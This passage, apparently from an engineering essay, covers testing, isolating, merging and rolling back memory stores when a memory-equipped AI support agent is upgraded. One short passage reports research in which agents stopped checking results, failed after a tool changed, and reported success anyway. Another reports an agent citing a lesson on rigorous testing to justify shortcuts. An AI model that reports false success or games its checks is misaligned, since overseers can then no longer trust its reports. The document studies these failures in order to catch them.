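In every row, the model did better with the other model's memories than with none. Tablan and colleagues take this as good evidence that memories carry over between models, and it does suggest that an agent can make some use of another's notes. But as with adapters, the choice of comparison matters. After version B is withdrawn, version A reads B's records where it would otherwise have read its own. Compared with the reader's own memories, the other model's are worse in five rows, equal in one and better in two.

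The bank study's comparison slightly favors the other model's store, which was complete from the start, while each model's own store began empty and filled up during the trial. By its fourth attempt, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 48 of the 97 tasks (49%) with its own store, well above the 31% it reached with Mistral Large's rules. Mistral Large solved 23 of 97 (24%) on its fourth attempt with its own store, and still did better with Claude Sonnet 5's rules.

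Both readers that did better with memories they had not written were using those of a stronger model or a more thorough note-taker. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) found the same with questions about images, where the smallest model did better with larger models' memories than with its own, while the larger models did about the same or slightly worse. So rolling back from a strong version B to a weaker version A may do little harm in this respect. The risk is greater if version B was a cheaper model the team was testing to save money.

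Averaging over both directions can hide the effect of changing the writer. Goyal and Ray predicted that notes would lose more than five points on average after such a change. The average was close to zero, because a gain of 10 points in one direction nearly cancelled out a loss of 13 in the other.

Misreading apparently caused little of the lost accuracy in Goyal and Ray's experiment. They gave the readers the right notes directly, then the original events, and compared the scores. About 80% of the loss came from the writing stage, where facts had gone missing or become unusable. In a calibration run with a larger space allowance, Llama's notes kept 64.5% of the required evidence and Qwen's kept 85.6%. Rewriting the notes in the reader's own style didn't help.

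Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) put more weight on wording in *Rosetta Memory*. When they rewrote the same core memory in several related forms, models' answers varied with the form. They also built a system that adapts memories to each reader, which gave them a reason to look for this effect. The two findings are compatible because rewording can change individual answers without making them worse on average.

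A model can leave out of its memories the things it does by default. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), several models controlled a robot arm using notes written by GPT-6-Astra. Gemini 3.8 Flash more than doubled its success rate with them. But GPT-6-Astra always closes the gripper fully on an object it has lifted, so it never wrote this down, and other models didn't pick up the habit. Similarly, if version B of a support agent always looks up the order date before it discusses a refund, it could leave that step out of the records that version A later reads.

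Agents do misread memories. Kim and colleagues found cases in which an agent used a lesson about rigorous testing to justify shortcuts, and others in which it applied a way of writing files in R to a C++ program. They don't report how often this happened, and the cases aren't specific to memories from another model.

*Experience Rot* (2026) raises a doubt about format versions. In its experiments, agents stopped checking their results after using a tool successfully. When the tool changed without notice, they repeated what had worked before, failed, and reported success. Attaching version labels to the stored experience didn't reliably help. Checking the stored result helped reliably but required extra model calls.

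That differs from a change of memory format, but the lesson probably carries over. A program that finds "format 2" on a file runs different code, whereas a language model that finds it in its prompt has only a little more text to interpret. The software should therefore check the label and either convert the record or leave it out before building the prompt.

Fixed fields help more. Goyal and Ray also had both models store each fact as a subject, a relation and a value (project A, deadline, Friday), with a list of relations set in advance. When either model read a store the other had written, its accuracy changed by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers had designed the list around the events in their own scripts, and real customers will mention things that no list covers. But the support team can write such a list for the few facts an agent acts on, such as refunds,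 addresses and allergies. A `status` field would stop version A from mistaking a request for a promise. It wouldn't stop version B from saving `promised` when the customer had only asked, because `promised` is a valid value.

### An upgrade-downgrade test for an agent

These results vary so much with the pair of models, the direction and the format that a team has to test its own two versions. Amazon does this for ordinary software with a method called upgrade-downgrade testing. In a test environment with simulated traffic, engineers deploy the new program to about half the servers, then to the rest, and then roll back in the same two steps. Each stage lasts long enough for every background job to run at least once. Amazon learned to use several servers and upgrade them gradually after errors reached production undetected because the old and new programs had never run side by side in its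 test environments.

For the support agent, the team could script 50 customers, each with a series of conversations, random order numbers and voucher codes, as Goyal and Ray did.

1. Version A handles the first half of each customer's conversations, saves its memories and answers a set of questions about the customer.
2. Version B answers the same questions from version A's records. It then handles the second half of the conversations, adding to the store and changing it.
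3. The prepared version A takes over the mixed store and answers questions about the whole history.
4. In a separate store, the prepared version A handles all the conversations alone and answers the same final questions.

The difference between the scores in steps 3 and 4 shows how much reverting hurts performance. Without step 4, the team might blame version B for questions that version A can't answer anyway. The team should also let the consolidation job run after reverting to version A, since version B's last records can arrive late.

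The test itself needs a check. Goyal and Ray confirmed that scores fell when they removed or corrupted the memories, and found four bugs in their set-up by doing so. The support team can rerun step 3 with the original version A, which can't read the `status` field. If it scores as well as the prepared version, the questions don't depend on the new format, so the test can't show whether the prepared version reads it correctly.

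Goyal and Ray calculated that they needed 48 histories to detect a five-point difference. They counted each history as one data point, however many questions it contained, so asking more questions about the same few customers doesn't replace adding customers. They also tried a quick check of 20 questions, but its estimate of accuracy on the remaining questions was off by about 10 points on average. That is accurate enough to reject an obviously bad release but not to approve a good one.

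A single overall score isn't enough either. If 5% of the questions concern refunds and version A gets all of them wrong, its total falls by at most five points, which might be mistaken for noise. The team should score each kind of question separately, with extra questions on anything that could lead to a payment.

The test would have caught version B's false promises only if some of the scripted customers asked for a refund and did not get one. A team that wrote its questions only around the new format could easily leave out such customers.

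## Keeping a canary version's writes apart until it is approved

If scripted customers miss a fault such as version B's false promises, the 5,000 real customers in the canary trial are the first to meet it. The team can still keep the fault out of everyone else's conversations by having version B save its records in a separate *trial store* during the trial. Version B cannot change the live memory, or *base store*. The team discards the trial store if it rejects version B.

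Database engineers have long kept unproven data separate from live data. The closest methods for agent memory are shadow tables, database branches and a practice called write-audit-publish, but none of them is sufficient.

### Shadow tables

A *shadow table* is a copy of a live table in its new form. A tool fills the copy in the background, then swaps it in for the original. *Behind the scenes*, an article by Guevara and Noach for the database company PlanetScale, describes the four steps that such tools share.

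1. The tool creates an empty table with the same structure as the live one.
2. It applies the schema change to the empty table, which takes moments because there are no rows to convert.
3. It copies the existing rows across, tracks new changes to the live table and applies those to the copy too.
4. When the two tables match, it moves the live table aside and puts the shadow table in its place.

Step 3 takes the most care because customers keep changing the live table. If a customer changes her name after the tool has copied her row, the copy is out of date. Vitess therefore copies a batch of rows as they stood at one moment, applies any later changes to rows it has already copied, and then moves on to the next batch. It can skip changes to rows it hasn't reached because it will copy those in their latest form anyway.

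GitHub's *gh-ost*, a MySQL tool, finds the changes by reading the binary log, MySQL's record of every write. Engineers can pause it completely when the database is busy and postpone the swap until someone is there to watch. In its test mode, gh-ost builds the new table on a replica (a second copy of the database) and leaves out the swap, so engineers can compare the two tables. GitHub runs this test continuously on its production tables.

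Engineers can drop the shadow table at any point before the swap because no customer depends on it yet. A trial store should be as easy to drop. But a swap doesn't work for agent memory. When engineers swap database tables, both hold the same facts in different forms. By the end of the support agent's trial week, the base store has gained 53,200 records from version A that the trial store lacks, and the trial store holds 2,800 that exist nowhere else. Replacing the base store with the trial store would delete a week of version A's work, so the team needs to merge the two.

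### Database branches

A database branch lets a program change data without affecting the main copy. *Zeta-Lite* (Zhang, 2026) describes a small database that runs in a web browser and is meant partly for agent memory. Creating a branch in this database only records the current time. A program working on the branch reads the main database as it stood at that time plus the branch's own writes, which programs working on the main database cannot read. The team can later merge the branch, drop it, or *rebase* it, which moves its starting point forward to the latest state of the main database. All this takes little extra work because the database already keeps dated versions of every row.

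Larger databases offer branches too. In Zhang's comparison, Dolt has Git-style branches, diffs and merges, and Neon gives PostgreSQL branches that share unchanged data with their parent. PlanetScale uses branches mainly to prepare and deploy schema changes.

A branch suits a canary version better than a shadow table does, because the branch can hold data that the main copy lacks. However, the branch doesn't pick up later changes to the main database. If staff correct a customer's address there on day three, version B keeps reading the old address until the team rebases the branch.

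A branch also covers only what is in the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent working in a Python program connected to a database. Branching only the database leaves the program with outdated information about it, while branching only the program lets its database changes leak into every other branch. The support agent has similar leaks. If the software builds a short customer profile from version B's records and caches it elsewhere, version A may read the profile after the trial. Saved conversations can leak in the same way if the agent searches them, as ChatGPT does. The team has to keep these profiles and conversations apart as well, or at least mark them with the version that produced them.

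### Write-audit-publish

Write-audit-publish is a way to add data to a data warehouse, a large database that a company uses for reports and analysis. *Data Engineering Patterns* (Moffatt, 2023) explains its three steps. A job writes new data where no report reads it, a check compares the data with the quality rules, and the team publishes the data to where reports read it only after that check. Netflix popularised the practice in 2017, but it isn't common. When Moffatt asked on four social networks who used it, most of those who replied had never heard of it.

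Apache Iceberg, a format for very large tables, can keep unapproved writes on a separate branch. Iceberg's *Branching and Tagging* describes creating an audit branch that lasts a week, writing to it, validating it, and then "fast-forwarding" the main table to the end of the branch. Iceberg can also publish a single checked snapshot. Apache's *Integrated Audits Streamlined* notes that this changes only the table's metadata, so it copies no data.

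An incident at Netflix shows why data needs its own check. *The Data Canary* (Netflix, 2026) reports that someone fixing an earlier problem accidentally emptied a data feed for some titles, and playback failed. Netflix's canary releases didn't catch the error because no code had changed. Similarly, a team that watches only version B's replies during a canary trial would miss the agent's false record about the cracked kettle, because its reply was correct.

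The fault would hardly show up in later replies either. If every customer has a 2% chance of making contact each day, the trial's 700 contacts come from about 659 people, so about 41 are return visits. In roughly 16 of those, version B would find a false promise it had made earlier. Customers with an open problem probably return more often, which would raise that number, but it would still be small beside 700.

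So someone has to audit the records. Moffatt notes that programs can easily enforce much of data quality, such as rules about empty fields and permitted ranges. But "Refund promised for kettle" passes all these rules whether or not it is true, so a reviewer has to check it against the conversation it came from. If 10% of the records are faulty, a random sample of 30 gives the reviewer a 96% chance of finding at least one faulty record. If 1% are faulty, a sample of that size would miss them all about three times in four, and the reviewer would need about 300 records for a 95% chance of finding one.

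*memorywire* (2026) goes further and proposes that a person approve each write after seeing how it would change the store. Version B writes 400 records a day, so reviewing them at three minutes each would take 20 hours. Automatic validation takes less staff time. In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) describe a data-analysis agent that updates its memory only with validated steps and discards failed attempts. Their checks combine program errors with measures of the model's confidence. A false note about a refund causes no program error, so a support team would have to rely on the confidence measures, which are weaker signals.

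The trial can't follow write-audit-publish exactly, even with a good audit, because version B has to read its own records before anyone has approved them. A customer who gives it her new address on Monday expects it to use that address on Wednesday. The trial store protects the 95,000 customers outside the trial, but the 5,000 in it still depend on unaudited records.

### How a trial store works

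The closest model is the file system described in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), in which each agent works in its own branch. The branch stores only the files the agent has changed and a marker for each file it has deleted. All other files come from the parent. The same arrangement works for memory records.

| Operation by version B | What the software does |
|---|---|
| Add a record | Saves it in the trial store |
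| Change a record | Saves the new text in the trial store under the old record's identifier, with a copy of the base text it replaces |
| Delete a record | Saves a deletion mark and a copy of the base text in the trial store, and leaves the base record alone |
| Fetch a record | Looks in the trial store first. If it finds neither a record nor a deletion mark there, it looks in the base store |
| Search by meaning | Searches both stores, drops every base record that the trial store has replaced or marked as deleted, and ranks the rest together |

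Version A reads and writes only the base store. Suppose that store contains "Prefers email" and version B changes it to "Prefers phone". Version B now reads "Prefers phone", but the base record hasn't changed. When version B searches, the software leaves out the replaced base record, so version B finds only the new text.

When the agent needs the eight best records, the software should request eight from the base store plus the number of this customer's records that the trial store has replaced or deleted. If it requests only eight, it may have to drop three of them and be left with five. With the larger request, at least eight will remain after the replaced and deleted records are dropped, if she has that many, and the software can rank them with the eight best from the trial store. When version B merges several base records into one, the software has to drop all of the source records.

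If version B also uses a new embedding model, the team has to build the second index of the base store before the trial begins, or the software can't rank the two stores' results together.

Unlike a branch, this design reads the current base store, so version B picks up staff corrections to any record it hasn't changed. The trial store also stays small, with 2,800 records after a week.

To reject version B, the team discards the trial store and returns its customers to version A. Some of version B's records may still arrive after that. The software should choose the store based on which version held the conversation, because choosing by the customer's current version would put those late records in the base store. Zhang's database returns an error when a program tries to use a dropped branch, and an attempt to write a late record from version B should also return an error.

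If a customer in the trial asks the shop to erase her data, the software has to remove the text from both stores immediately, without waiting for the team's decision. A deletion mark isn't enough because it only hides the text from version B.

### Merging the trial store into the base store

If the team approves version B, the trial store's changes have to go into the base store, which may have changed in the meantime. For each record that version B changed, the software compares the base text from when version B first replaced it, the current base text, and the trial text.

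| Base text at the start | Base text now | Trial store | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers email | Prefers email | Prefers phone | Prefers phone |
| Prefers email | Prefers email | Deletion mark | The software deletes the record |
| Prefers email | Prefers phone | Prefers phone | Nothing to do |
| Prefers email | Prefers text messages | Prefers phone | Conflict |
| No record | No record | Allergic to wool | The software adds the record |

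If the software compared only "Prefers email" in the base store with "Prefers phone" in the trial store, it couldn't determine whether version B had changed the entry or missed a change made in the base store.

In the support agent's trial, version B adds 2,100 records and overwrites 700. Suppose staff corrected 7 of those 700 in the base store during the week. If version B is approved, the software adds the 2,100 new records to the base store, replaces 693 and leaves the other 7 for a person to decide. That person should usually keep the customer's latest statement, so each record needs the date of the conversation it came from.

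Databases leave their users to decide how to settle differences in meaning between branches. *Beyond Memory* (2026), a design for storing the state of long-lived agents, supports branches and deliberately leaves that decision open too. The evidence for having a language model settle the differences is discouraging. *LatticeMind* (2026) replayed two real series of code changes, mixed with outdated and mistaken notes, and then tested how well the resulting memory could answer questions. Merging the notes with a language model scored 0.61 overall, while simply joining them together scored 0.18. A language model that scores 0.61 is hard to trust with a customer's address.

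The comparison can also miss conflicts, because it works record by record. Suppose version B adds "Prefers phone" as a new record while a member of staff adds "Prefers email" to the base store. The records have different identifiers, so the software keeps both. *GitOfThoughts* (Shekar, Abhishek and Krishnan, 2026) tested this with agents that store their memory in Git, planting five contradictions between two agents' lessons. Git reported all five as conflicts, while simply joining the files together kept all five without a warning. Git caught them only because each topic had its own file. When the file names came from the content instead, Git also kept the contradictory lessons. The test was small and used placeholder lessons, but the same problem can affect any record-by-record comparison. For the support agent, identifiers such as "customer 4711, contact preference" would make two new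 records on the same subject conflict.

Even that doesn't catch a record that version B wrote because a search found nothing. Suppose version B searches for a customer's complaints, finds none and saves "No open complaints". The next day, staff add a complaint to the base store. No record has changed in both places, so the merge goes through, and the customer now has both a complaint and a note that she has none. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, suggest treating an agent's searches as predicate reads, a database term for reads that depend on every record matching a condition, including records added later. A full check would rerun version B's searches at the merge. A simpler one is to send any customer whose base records have changed during the trial to a reviewer.

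### Assigning customers instead of requests

Keeping the writes apart is much easier if each customer stays with one version for the whole trial. Many canary releases send a random 5% of requests to the new version, which works for a service that stores nothing between requests. If an agent has memory, the same customer could speak to version B on Monday and version A on Wednesday. Version A can't read the trial store, so she would have to explain her problem again.

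Splitting by request would also spoil the test. Customers who spoke to version B would make about 42 further contacts in a week, but with 5% of requests going to version B, only about two of those would reach it again. The team would learn almost nothing about how version B reads the records it wrote. Both versions would change the same customers' records, which would create conflicts at the merge. If the team assigns each customer to one version instead, version A never writes to the records of anyone in the trial, so only staff and background jobs can cause conflicts.

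The software can assign customers by computing a number from 0 to 99 from each customer's identifier and sending those with 0 to 4 to version B. Each customer gets the same result every time, on every channel. If several people share one set of memories, such as the employees of a business customer, the software should use the account's identifier. Otherwise two colleagues could be talking to different versions about the same order.

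### When both versions share company-wide records

Some records aren't about a particular customer. An agent might learn that a courier is running late in Leeds, or that a certain kettle works again after a reset, and save this for use in all conversations. If version B saves such records in the base store, the trial store no longer isolates all of version B's writes.

Suppose version B saves "Kettle refunds need no inspection" as a company-wide record. Version B handles 100 contacts a day and version A handles 1,900, so version A will have 19 times as many chances to act on the mistake. The team may not notice, because a canary trial compares the two versions, and here both get worse together.

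Recommendation systems have the same problem when two algorithms under test learn from shared data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes a field experiment on a large platform in which one group's algorithm recommended more new content, and that group consumed more of it. The control group began to consume more of it too, although its algorithm was unchanged, because that algorithm was learning from the first group's behaviour. The experimenters had assigned whole countries to one group or the other, so influence between friends is an unlikely explanation. Researchers call the resulting error *symbiosis bias*.

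The bias can even make the worse version look better. Li and colleagues prove this for bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options and learn each one's reward only by trying it. A "greedy" algorithm always picks whatever has done best so far. On its own, it can settle permanently on a poor option, and its losses then grow in proportion to the number of choices it makes. When it shares data with an algorithm that keeps trying alternatives, its total loss stays below a fixed limit because the other algorithm does the exploring. The greedy algorithm therefore performs better in the experiment. If the worse algorithm is worse because it tries too many alternatives, sharing data leaves the ranking correct.

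An agent's memory works differently from a bandit algorithm, but a support agent could run into something similar. Suppose version B asks customers what fixed their appliance and saves the answers as company-wide tips. The tips raise the share of problems each version solves from 70% to 80%, but the extra question makes 2% of customers give up.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved in a trial with shared tips | 80% | 78% |
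| Problems solved if each version ran alone | 70% | 78% |

The trial favours version A by two points, although version B is better by eight.

Li and colleagues propose a warning sign for teams that are changing each version's share of traffic. If overall results get worse as the seemingly better version gets more traffic, the comparison is probably wrong. In the example, the supply of tips would slowly run out as customers moved to version A. The proof covers only bandit algorithms, and a seasonal rise in difficult questions could produce the same pattern, so a support team should treat it as a reason to investigate.

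It is better to avoid the bias by keeping each version's company-wide records apart. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) discusses designs that do this for recommendation data, and their drawback. Each algorithm has less data to learn from, so the results are noisier. Li and colleagues add that this most affects an algorithm with few users. Version B would build its tips from 100 contacts a day and version A from 1,900, and version A could perform better for that reason alone.

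To deal with this, the team assigns another 5,000 customers to version A as a control group and gives that group a trial store too. Each group saves its company-wide records in its own trial store, so each learns from about 700 contacts. Both also read whatever the other 90,000 customers' conversations add to the base store, which helps or harms them equally.

Another advantage of the control group is that it runs the same software as version B, including the search through two stores. Without this, a comparison can easily go wrong. In one test in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026), an apparent 37-point gain in accuracy from memory fell to one point once both groups used the same step to extract the model's answer. The researchers had corrected that step in only one group. In their earlier comparisons, nothing read the saved memory, so both groups ran without it. The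 support team can guard against unread memory by counting how often version B's prompts include a record from the trial store.

There are few company-wide records, and each affects many customers, so it is reasonable to require a person's approval for each one before it reaches the base store. Software teams already have a process for this. In *Why Git Is the Memory Solution for the Agentic Development Lifecycle* (2026), coding agents can share a memory only after the related code has passed review and automatic tests, so the model doesn't judge its own work. There is no automatic test for a support agent's record such as "Kettle refunds need no inspection", but someone who knows the refund policy would reject it immediately.

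### What rejecting version B costs

At the end of the week, an auditor finds the false promises and the team rejects version B. Discarding the trial store removes all 280 faulty records. The base store still holds the 53,200 records that version A wrote and the 700 older records that version B replaced only in the trial store.

The team also throws away 2,520 sound records, 90% of what version B wrote. The agent loses what about 659 customers told it that week. If one of them mentioned a wool allergy, for example, version A won't have a record of it. The team can avoid most of this loss by having version A's memory writer process the same conversations in the background during the trial.

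The team learns more from a longer trial but also loses more if it rejects version B. A four-week trial would produce about 640 return visits instead of 41, so faults in how version B uses its own records would be far easier to see. But rejecting version B would then discard about 10,000 sound records. If the team isn't saving those records in some other way, a short trial with a careful audit is probably better.

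### Support in current memory products

Anthropic's memory service has most of the features needed to keep a canary's writes apart. A team can create one store per customer and attach up to eight stores to a session, each with read-only or read-write access. The service enforces read-only access, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a read-only store for the whole organisation beside read-write stores for individual users. This would also keep version B from changing company-wide records. Read-write is the default, so the team has to set read-only access explicitly.

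The service has no dedicated trial store, so the team can copy a customer's store when she first contacts version B and give version B only the copy. This is simpler than attaching her usual store read-only beside an empty one for new records. With two stores, the model would find "Prefers email" in one folder and "Prefers phone" in the other, and nothing would hide the older record. A customer has about 22 records on average after a year, so copying the stores of 659 customers means copying about 14,500 records.

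When the team merges the copy back, the service's fingerprint check prevents the merge from overwriting any base record that has changed since the copy was made. New records get similar protection if each topic has a fixed path, such as a file for contact preferences, because creating a record never overwrites an existing one. The drawback of copying is that version B misses staff corrections made after the copy.

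Google Cloud's Memory Bank files each record under a *scope*, a set of labels such as the customer's number. When it generates memories, it consolidates new information only with records of the same scope, so adding a trial label would keep version B's records apart. The team would again have to copy the customer's existing records into the trial scope, or version B would have nothing to update and would save duplicates.

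Labelling revisions with the agent version isn't enough to keep version B's writes apart, because version A reads labelled and unlabelled records alike. Finding everything version B wrote would also be slow. The documented filter works on the revisions of one record at a time, so the team would need 2.2 million requests to search the 2.2 million records in the base store. If version B wrote to a separate scope, the team would need only the list of customers in the trial.

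## Writing to the old and the new store at once and comparing them

Discarding the trial store also discards a week of information that customers gave the agent. Database engineers risk a similar loss when they move data to a new store while customers keep changing it. They reduce the risk with a *dual write*, which records each change in both stores. If the new store turns out to be faulty, the old one is still complete.

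### Stripe's four steps

*Migrating bajillions of database records at Stripe* (Heaton, 2015) describes how engineers at the payments company moved legally required details about merchants, such as business names and tax numbers, from two old tables into a new one. They couldn't stop taking payments during the move, so they worked in stages.

1. The program copied every change in the old tables to the new one. No other code read the new table yet, so the engineers could correct errors in it at their leisure. After a few days they copied the older data across and checked that the tables agreed.
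2. A switch sent reads to the new table, while the program still wrote to both. If an error appeared, the engineers could turn the switch off and read from the old tables again at once.
3. Once they were confident in the new table, they stopped writing to the old columns and dropped them.
4. They logged every remaining use of the old names in the program and replaced each one. They removed the last of the old code after the log had stayed empty for two to seven days.

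Stripe later moved hundreds of millions of subscription records in much the same way, as Jacqueline Xu described in *Online Migrations at Scale* (2017).

As with the column rename, going back is easy only while something keeps the old data up to date. Huizer sets the same condition in *Shared-Database Blue-Green Deployments in Practice*. In the support agent's trial, nothing has kept the base store up to date for version B's customers.

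### How two stores drift apart

Kleppmann (2015), in *Using logs to build a solid data infrastructure*, recommends avoiding dual writes because of two well-known faults.

The first fault is that writes can reach the two stores in different orders. Suppose a customer changes her contact preference to phone and, a second later, to text message. A different copy of the program handles each change and writes it to both stores. The old store receives "phone" and then "text message", but the new store receives them in the reverse order. Every write succeeds, so no error appears, but the stores will disagree until someone changes the preference again.

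The second fault occurs when one write succeeds and the other fails, perhaps because the network drops out between them. A transaction prevents this within a single database, but two separate stores usually can't share a transaction, so one of them misses the change. Kleppmann warns that a team may discover such a mismatch six months later with no idea how it arose.

His remedy is to write each change once, to a *log*, an ordered list that programs can only add to. Software for each store then reads the log from the beginning and applies the changes in order. Both stores therefore get the changes in the same order, which removes the first fault. The software also records how far it has read, so after a failure it resumes from that point and misses nothing. A team can build an experimental store from the same log and discard it without affecting the others. The drawback is that a store may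 briefly lack a change that the program has just logged.

### Running version A's memory writer beside version B

The support agent's saved conversations are already close to a log. While version B's memory writer fills the trial store, version A's memory writer can read the same conversations and save its own records in the base store.

This takes 700 extra memory-writing calls in the week, 5% more than the 14,000 the agent makes anyway. If the memory service uses separate calls for extraction and consolidation, both numbers double and the share stays the same. Version A's memory writer adds about 2,800 records, which brings the week's total in the base store to the 56,000 it would have reached without a trial. If the team rejects version B, the customer who mentioned her wool allergy doesn't have to repeat it.

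The team could save the conversations and make these calls only after rejecting version B. That would be cheaper whenever the team approves the version, but during the trial the team would have no records to compare with version B's.

Only the memory writer should run twice, because running all of version A beside version B could issue a second refund. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) describes a tool that runs old and new code on the same input, gives the user the old code's result and records any difference. GitHub uses it only for code that reads data, because new code that writes to the live database could change what users see. Memory writers avoid most of that danger if each version writes to its own store.

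Version A's notes can still affect version B, because version B reads the base store for anything it hasn't changed itself. It would find version A's notes on version B's conversations there, and the trial would no longer show how well version B works from its own memories. The software therefore has to label the records that version A's memory writer makes from trial conversations and leave them out of version B's searches. When that memory writer changes an older record, it should save the new text beside the old so that version B still sees the old text. If the team approves version B, the software drops the labelled records before the merge, which would otherwise report conflicts for a large share of the trial's customers.

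Version A's memory writer should also save no company-wide records from these conversations, because version A would use them with customers outside the trial.

Using conversations as a log takes more care than using a database log. A customer may send an email minutes after a chat, and the software has to process them in that order for each store. Kafka, the log software that Kleppmann discusses, splits a log into partitions and guarantees order only within each one, so all of a customer's conversations belong in the same partition.

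Retries are harder. Suppose a memory writer saves two of a conversation's four records and then crashes. When it processes the conversation again, it may word the same two facts differently, leaving near-duplicates in the store that an exact-match check won't find. To prevent this, the software can save all four records and its new position in the log in one transaction.

### The conversations still contain version B's words

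Version A's memory writer sees only what was said to and by version B. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a test set for errors in agents' memories, includes an example of how an assistant's mistake can get into the store. An assistant tells a user that it remembers how her friends Linda and Mark supported her. She replies that it was Linda and Joseph, but the memory system saves Mark.

In the first conversation about the cracked kettle, version B replied correctly, so version A's memory writer can save "Asked for a refund for a cracked kettle." But when the customer returns, version B reads its own false record and tells her that the refund is on its way. The conversation now contains a promise from the shop's agent, and version A's memory writer would be right to record it.

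About 16 of the trial's 41 return visits would involve a false promise of this kind. If the software logs which records it adds to each prompt, the team can find those conversations and have someone read them, which would take about 48 minutes at three minutes each.

Limiting version A's memory writer to the customer's own statements would be simpler, but it would lose genuine commitments such as "a colleague will call on Friday". Recording who made each statement would be better, though the memory writer still couldn't recover an order number that version B never asked for.

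### Comparing facts instead of text

Running both memory writers gives the team two accounts of every conversation in the trial. Even in a database, where a team can compare the old and new values directly, the comparison takes thought. *Running out of runway* (Ortman and Oh, 2026) describes how Temporal, a software company, moved its billing data to a new database. For six weeks it sent each query to both databases and gave customers the old one's answer. The engineers spent much of their effort deciding which differences mattered, and they settled on three groups of differences, which also suit memory records.

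| Treatment | Example from Temporal | Example from the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Sums that differ slightly through rounding | "Prefers email" and "Likes to hear from us by email" |
| Expect | More recent usage in the new database, because its data was fresher | A `status` field that only version B saves |
| Investigate | Totals that differ because of an error in a query | `asked` in one store and `promised` in the other |

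The engineers didn't need the old database to catch their most serious fault. Some totals had grown too large for their number type, so the new database reported negative usage, which is impossible. The support team can make a similar check by looking up each promised refund in the shop's payment system. If the refund isn't there, someone should read the conversation. Sometimes the promise will be real and a colleague won't have entered the refund yet, so the team should run the same check on version A's records for comparison.

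Temporal started its comparison with a few very large accounts, and small accounts would never have revealed the fault. For a memory writer, the difficult cases are probably long conversations. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) combined chat sessions into sessions two, four and eight times as long and ran existing memory systems on them. MemU, one of these systems, saved fewer records and fewer words from the longer sessions, although they contained the same information. Two memory writers may therefore agree on short chats but omit different facts from long ones, so the comparison has to count missing facts as well as conflicting ones.

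Comparing the records' text won't find these differences. "Refund requested for kettle" and "Refund promised for kettle" differ by one word, and their embeddings are probably close, while two records that mean the same may share no words. The team should split every record into single facts, much like those in Goyal and Ray's fixed-field store, and match the facts that have the same subject and property. For the kettle conversation, the result might look like this.

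| Subject and property | Version A's memory writer | Version B's memory writer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, condition | "arrived cracked" | "has a crack" | Same meaning |
| Kettle, refund status | `asked` | `promised` | Conflict |
| Customer, contact preference | "email" | No record | Missing from version B |
| Kettle, preferred replacement | No record | "same model in red" | Missing from version A |

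Ordinary code can compare refund statuses, because they come from a fixed list. For the other values, a language model has to judge whether two phrases mean the same. Models can do this well when they have a reference answer. *SubtleMemory* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge model with human markers on 225 answers and found an agreement score of 0.963, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But neither memory writer provides a reference answer. Contradictions were also the hardest part of the benchmark. Even when GPT-5.4 received exactly the relevant conversations, it handled 68.7% of contradictory memories correctly, against 94.6% of merely similar ones. The judge model is therefore better suited to finding differences than to deciding which memory writer is right.

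To settle that, a reviewer has to go back to the conversation. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested an automatic check in which a model rates how well the available text supports a proposed memory. The model gives five ratings from 0 to 1, and the software saves the memory only if they average at least 0.7. Half of the proposed memories in the tests were wrong. With short, clear source texts, only 1.2% of the memories the software saved were wrong. With long real conversations, where it first had to retrieve the supporting text from memory, it saved about 15 of 50 wrong facts and rejected 21 of 50 correct ones.

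Support conversations are short, which should help, but the check tends to reject facts that a conversation only implies, and customers imply a great deal. The team can use the check to decide which records a person reads first, but shouldn't let it approve version B.

The support team could also compare the two stores without matching records, by having one model answer questions from each. Yang and colleagues used this method to compare memories that several models had written from the same information. Because the same model answered each time, differences in the answers came mainly from how the memories were written. The team would learn nothing, however, about facts that its questions didn't cover.

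### Comparing version A with itself first

Version A's memory writer can produce different records when it processes the same conversation twice. A count of differences between versions A and B therefore means little until the team knows how many to expect between two runs of version A.

X's *Diffy* (2015) describes a testing tool built on this idea. It sends each request to three copies of a service, two running the old code and one running the new. The two old copies often respond differently, for example because a response includes the time the server produced it. Diffy counts how often the old copies differ from each other and how often the new copy differs from the old. If the two rates are about the same for some type of difference, it treats that type as noise.

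A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. At 0, a model should give the same output every time. *MEME* (2026) explains that outputs from models running on a provider's servers still vary, partly because rounding depends on which other requests the server is processing.

The effect on overall scores can be small. *MemCode* (2026) ran its whole memory system six times at temperature 0 and got between 1,199 and 1,212 of 1,540 questions right. But similar totals can hide changes in accuracy on particular types of question. Between the first and third runs, accuracy rose on questions that need a single fact and fell on questions that combine several. In *MEME*'s repeated runs, which used only ten test histories, one system's accuracy on one type of question had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

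The provider may also change the model. In *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), three runs with freshly written memories scored 30.2%, 30.3% and 30.6%, while answers from the same set-up in June scored 28.2%. The scores differed because a hosted model had changed over the months. The support team should therefore do both of version A's runs during the trial week instead of reusing an older measurement.

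A second run of version A's memory writer adds another 700 calls, which brings the extra cost to 10%. The records from this run go into a temporary store that no agent reads. If version B's fault were ten times rarer, so that only 28 of its 2,800 records contained a false promise, the counts of differing records might be as follows.

| | Version A against version A | Version A against version B |
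|---|---|---|
| All records | 84 (3%) | 112 (4%) |
| Records about refund status | 3 | 31 |

The first row is very weak evidence of a fault. Its gap of 28 is about twice the standard error, and the true uncertainty is larger because errors in the same conversation tend to occur together. The second row leaves little doubt that there is a fault. The team should count each type of difference separately, as Diffy does, especially the types that can lead to a payment.

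### How many records to review

If a share p of the records is faulty, a random sample of n records contains no faulty one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, the team must sample at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) records. This gives the audit's sample sizes of about 30 records for a 10% fault rate and 300 for a 1% rate.

| Share of faulty records | Chance that 30 records include none | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
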